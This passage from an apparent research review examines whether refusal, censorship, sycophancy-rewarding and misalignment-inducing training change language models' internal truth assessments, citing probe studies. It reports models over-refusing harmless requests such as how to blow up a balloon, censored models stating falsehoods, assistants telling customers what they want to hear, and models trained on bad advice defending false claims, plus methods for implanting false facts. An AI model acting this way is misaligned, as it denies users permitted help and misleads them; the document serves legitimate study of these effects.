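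Kim and Kim also examined which words in a harmless request most affected the model's uncertainty about how to begin its reply. After training on reasons alone, the most influential word carried the meaning of the request in 78 of 79 cases. After training on an apology plus reasons, it did so in only 7 of the 79. In 48 cases the word merely looked risky, and in the other 24 it had little to do with the content.

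The apology's meaning explains only part of this. When Kim and Kim replaced it with "Thank you for asking!", the model answered 44% of the harmless lookalikes, still far below the 71% it answered with no fixed opening. Any stock opening seems to make the model more likely to react to surface features, perhaps because a single predictable phrase is easy to associate with them. In another version, the apology appeared only when the request contained a particular word. When that word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless requests containing it, compared with 88% after training on reasons alone. There were only 50 such requests, so the difference is eight refusals.

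These results don't fit the distortion hypothesis well. Reasons contain far more information about a subject than an apology does, yet the models that learned from reasons alone sorted requests better. One explanation is that the reasons were mostly true, so a model could learn to write "Counterfeiting money is illegal" without unlearning any facts. The risk is that a model extends such reasons to subjects they don't fit. The version trained on apologies and reasons refused to explain how to blow up a balloon and warned that doing so could cause harm. It might represent balloons as dangerous, or it might just be writing the kind of sentence that usually follows an apology. Zhao and colleagues found that wrongly refused requests mostly look harmless in a model's activations, which favours the second possibility.

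Kim and Kim measured whether models could tell harmful requests from harmless ones, not true statements from false ones. Their general-knowledge scores come closer to measuring the second skill, and these showed no consistent drop. On MMLU, training on reasons alone gave the lowest score of the three main versions in Llama (46.5%, against 52.3% for apology plus reasons) and the highest in Mistral (50.9%, against 46.6%). Running truth probes on their models with statements about drugs or weapons could show whether training on reasons affects the assessment of facts more than training on apologies does.

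### Repeating a falsehood

Slocum and colleagues also analysed what made their implanted falsehoods take hold, which gives an idea of what refusal training would need in order to do the same. When Slocum and colleagues had another model revise the training documents, belief in the false fact grew substantially if the documents agreed more closely with one another's version of events and stated the false claim more directly. Making the documents look realistic mattered much less, and so did the standing of the people and institutions to whom they attributed the claim. (Replacing technical language with everyday wording did weaken belief somewhat.)

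The amount of training text also matters. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes similar training on five false facts, including one about Roman concrete and one about a vote on abortion in Kansas. Each model was trained on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens. Using fewer documents, or mixing in unrelated text, reduced the bias towards the false fact in the models' activations. It also affected a score for how far their answers agreed with the false fact.

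Refusal training rarely has this form. Its examples cover many subjects, with little information about each, but they repeat directly and consistently that certain kinds of request are dangerous, illegal or wrong. If refusal training implants any beliefs by the same route, we should expect the model to overestimate danger before it becomes mistaken about chemistry.

### Models trained to censor

Some developers train models to say false things about particular subjects. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues studied two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, that had learned to censor topics that are politically sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models sometimes refused or deflected, but often stated falsehoods. The researchers chose the 90 test questions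 because the larger model had answered them badly, so the rate of falsehoods does not represent ordinary use.

The same models sometimes gave correct answers, which suggests that they still had at least part of the knowledge. A second result supports this. When Casademunt and colleagues showed a model one of its own answers as though another model had written it, the model could tell true from false almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model. But when they asked the smaller model directly about its last reply, it confessed to inaccuracies more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

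Activation probes could also detect the censored falsehoods. Casademunt and colleagues take this as further evidence that the models represent whether what they say about these topics is true, but their method of training the probes makes that less certain. Each pair of training examples contained the same statement, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. Since only the instruction differed, a probe could have learned to detect something like an intention to mislead. That would still be evidence against distortion, because we would not expect a model that had come to represent the official version as true to resemble one instructed to lie.

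Methods that gave the smaller model no information about the topics raised the share of known facts it revealed over ten attempts from 26% to as much as 73%, so the additional facts must have come from the model itself. But no method removed all the falsehoods. Where they remain, the model may still be concealing the truth, may never have learned it, or may have changed its assessment. The censored models therefore show that a model trained to state falsehoods can still retain the truth, but they don't rule out that such training sometimes erases it.

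### Rewarding agreeable answers

Preference training can reward falsehoods that no one specified as a target. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who analysed human preference data from Anthropic and found that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs. Training against a model of those preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters also mark down replies that admit uncertainty or decline to answer, so training rewards confident assertion, but it does not measure this effect.

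In the shopping assistant that Liang and colleagues studied, such rewards weakened the link between what the assistant knew about a product and what it told the customer. The association between the two, measured by Cramér's V (0 for no relation, 1 for a perfect one), fell from 0.575 before the training to 0.269 after, although the assistant's multiple-choice answers did not become correspondingly confused.

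We would expect this if a cue about which answer will be rewarded protects the underlying assessment. The assistant could work out from the conversation what customers hoped to hear and earn its reward by saying it, without changing its estimate of whether the feature existed. Rewarding the same fixed opinion with every user would provide no such cue, and might change the assessment more.

### Playing a part and becoming misaligned

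Sturgeon and colleagues compared several kinds of training on the same model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, using both truth probes and conversation. The lightest kind taught the model to speak as a historical figure, such as Darwin, using 300 questions with answers in character. A more thorough method, called character training, started with a written description of the figure's outlook. Preference training then favoured replies that fitted this description over the model's own out-of-character replies, and finally the model learned from self-descriptions written in character. A third kind, without a historical figure, trained the model on bad medical advice. This made it broadly misaligned, much as incorrect advice did to GPT-4o in experiments by Wang and colleagues.

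| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Stood by a false claim when challenged | Later reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play examples | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first column uses the probe scale that runs from 0 for false statements to 1 for true ones. For the two historical-figure trainings, the claims are falsehoods the figure would have believed. For the medical-advice training, the shift is measured on statements that deny atrocities or praise the people responsible, and the last two columns cover a wider range of falsehoods.

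The role-playing model played its character convincingly, but it abandoned most of the character's false beliefs when a user asked whether it was sure. It defended 65% of the statements that were true both in the character's time and now, so it wasn't simply giving way to every challenge. Role-playing seems to have changed what the model says while leaving its assessment of what is true nearly intact.

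Training on the medical advice had a larger effect, and its effect on the probe was also selective. The probe's scores for denials of historical atrocities changed by 0.16 to 0.41 in the three models tested, while its scores for ordinary false facts changed by at most 0.11. This shift did not require training examples that mentioned the Holocaust. It also appeared, at 0.23, in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that Sturgeon and colleagues trained on insecure computer code, although that model gave misaligned answers only 1.3% of the time.

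This is the best evidence for distortion in any of these comparisons, because it undermines the assumption that training can change a model's assessments only of the claims it covers. But some of the statements are value judgements, such as that Stalin was a great leader, so a shift in their scores may reflect approval more than belief. Sturgeon and colleagues also found that the misaligned models would defend false statements about ordinary facts, even though the probe readings for those statements had barely changed. The models had become more willing to defend these statements without representing them as true, which is closer to a disposition shift.

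Sturgeon and colleagues repeated the comparison between role-play and bad advice with equal numbers of examples, because a larger amount of training might have explained the difference. With 7,049 examples each, role-play as the mathematician Ada Lovelace shifted Llama's readings by 0.17 and bad medical advice shifted them by 0.44. However, the two figures come from different sets of statements, and the second is well above the 0.28 measured in the main experiment for the same amount of medical advice. The order of the two shifts therefore seems more reliable than their sizes.

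### Why a rotated truth direction is not a changed belief

The same study measured how far each kind of training turned the truth direction. Training on role-play examples left it almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 between the old and new directions. After training that produced broad misalignment, the similarity was 0.35, 0.49 or 0.58, depending on the model. These figures don't necessarily measure how much the models' beliefs changed.

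A change in the truth direction doesn't necessarily mean a change in the assessment. Suppose that before training, true statements average (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), and that after training they average (0, 1) and (0, −1). The direction has turned by 90 degrees, so the cosine similarity between the old and new directions is 0, but a newly fitted probe would still separate true from false just as well. Individual statements can also change sides while the direction stays the same.

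The measurements support this. The 0.97 figure comes from layer 30 of Llama and the 0.58 figure from layer 56. At layer 56, role-play examples gave a similarity of 0.82 and character training gave 0.40, so character training turned the direction further than bad medical advice did. But it moved false claims less, by 0.12 at layer 30 and about 0.20 at layer 56.

Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a new probe to each trained model and also checked the result with the original probe and its original scale, which cannot detect anything that exists only along the new direction. If the rotation had caused the apparent shift, the shift should have been smaller or absent in this check. It was larger, with atrocity denials moving by 0.48 to 0.53 in the three models.

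The old probe can't distinguish a change in the scores of particular claims from an upward drift in the scores of all statements. The new probes removed any such drift by resetting the scale for each model. The two methods are prone to different errors, so their agreement on the direction of the shift is better evidence than either result alone.

### What "preference" and "belief" mean in comparisons of algorithms

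The choice of preference-training algorithm might also affect how much a model changes internally. Sinha, Garg and colleagues compared six algorithms on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026). For each prompt, they took the activation at the end of the reply that raters had preferred, **x**_c, and at the end of the rejected one, **x**_r. They then fitted a linear classifier to distinguish **x**_c − **x**_r from **x**_r − **x**_c, and tested how well it identified the preferred reply.

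Two of the algorithms, KTO and GRPO, made preferred and rejected replies easier to separate. PPO and SimPO left the separation about the same. DPO, the method in the toxicity experiments, and the related ORPO reduced it in the Llama and Qwen models. ORPO may have done so by damaging the models more generally, since the Llama model's score for reply quality fell from 6.33 to 2.12 out of 10. After DPO, that score rose slightly to 6.45, so a model can reply just as well while its activations separate good and bad replies less clearly.

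Sinha and colleagues suggest that DPO and ORPO do this because they treat each pair of replies as a classification problem. SimPO doesn't fit that explanation easily, because it used the same pairs as DPO but didn't show the same loss. The study also used no interventions to test causes.

None of this measures truth, because a rater may prefer one of two correct answers for being better organised, or one of two wrong answers for being more polite. The experiment also started with instruct models, so the comparison can't show what their first round of refusal training did. It is still a reason to record which algorithm a developer used. The same experiment would test the distortion hypothesis if it used true and false statements instead of preferred and rejected replies.

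Saha, Raina and colleagues (2026), in *MENTIS*, define a "belief" as a direction in activation space that makes the first token of a reference reply more probable. If that reply began with "I", the "belief" would be the direction that made the model more likely to write "I". They say explicitly that they don't mean a proposition the model takes to be true.

Their main measure does not use this direction. It takes all of a prompt's activations at two neighbouring layers and calculates a matrix *M* of how each number at one layer varies with each number at the next. The measure, which they call torsion, is the size of the part of *M* that changes sign when its rows and columns swap places:

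torsion = ‖(*M* − *M*ᵀ)/2‖

If *M* has the rows (2, 1) and (−1, 2), this part has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and its size is √2, or about 1.4. If *M* has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the size is 0. The size roughly measures how much the activations turn between layers, which Saha and colleagues offer as a proxy for how much the "belief" direction turns.

One study measured torsion in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters before and after preference training. Torsion rose more for concepts the study classed as normative, such as justice, than for those it classed as factual (1.74 against 1.47 on average). However, the concept with the largest change was "war", which the study classed as factual. In all four models, torsion also changed more on safe prompts than on unsafe ones, the opposite of what we would expect if preference training only attached a refusal to harmful requests.

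That result counts against the simplest version of gating, in which nothing changes except on requests the model refuses, but it doesn't show that any factual assessment changed. Across prompts, the shifts were between 0.002 and 0.008 from a starting level of almost 1, and learning a more helpful tone could also produce them. As Saha and colleagues acknowledge, their results are correlations, and nobody has established that the turning affects what the models do.

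### Where ordinary refusal training falls

Training seems most likely to change a model's assessment when it presents a falsehood as plain fact, repeats it consistently and includes no situation where the truth would be the better answer. The implanted facts meet all three conditions. The role-play examples, the shopping assistant and probably the censored models all had some cue for when to say something false, and in each case much of the underlying assessment survived. Such a cue doesn't always prevent a change, since character training tied its falsehoods to a named figure and still moved the probe readings somewhat.

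Ordinary refusal training teaches models to refuse in response to a cue, the kind of request, and seldom includes false statements about the withheld facts. It is therefore much closer to role-play than to implanted beliefs. Refused mathematics can be recovered, and truth directions remain stable in ordinary instruct models. Both findings are consistent with this comparison, although neither tests the dangerous subjects that real refusal training covers.

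The results with medical advice and insecure code mean we can't assume that an assessment will stay the same just because no training example mentions it. But those experiments rewarded bad advice and faulty work, while refusal training rewards withholding an answer, and no experiment has found a comparable shift in factual assessments from refusals alone. If refusal training does cause such a shift, it would be most likely when the refusals repeat sweeping or false claims about harm as their reasons, and least likely when they give no reasons. However, refusals without reasons make a model worse at recognising harmless requests.
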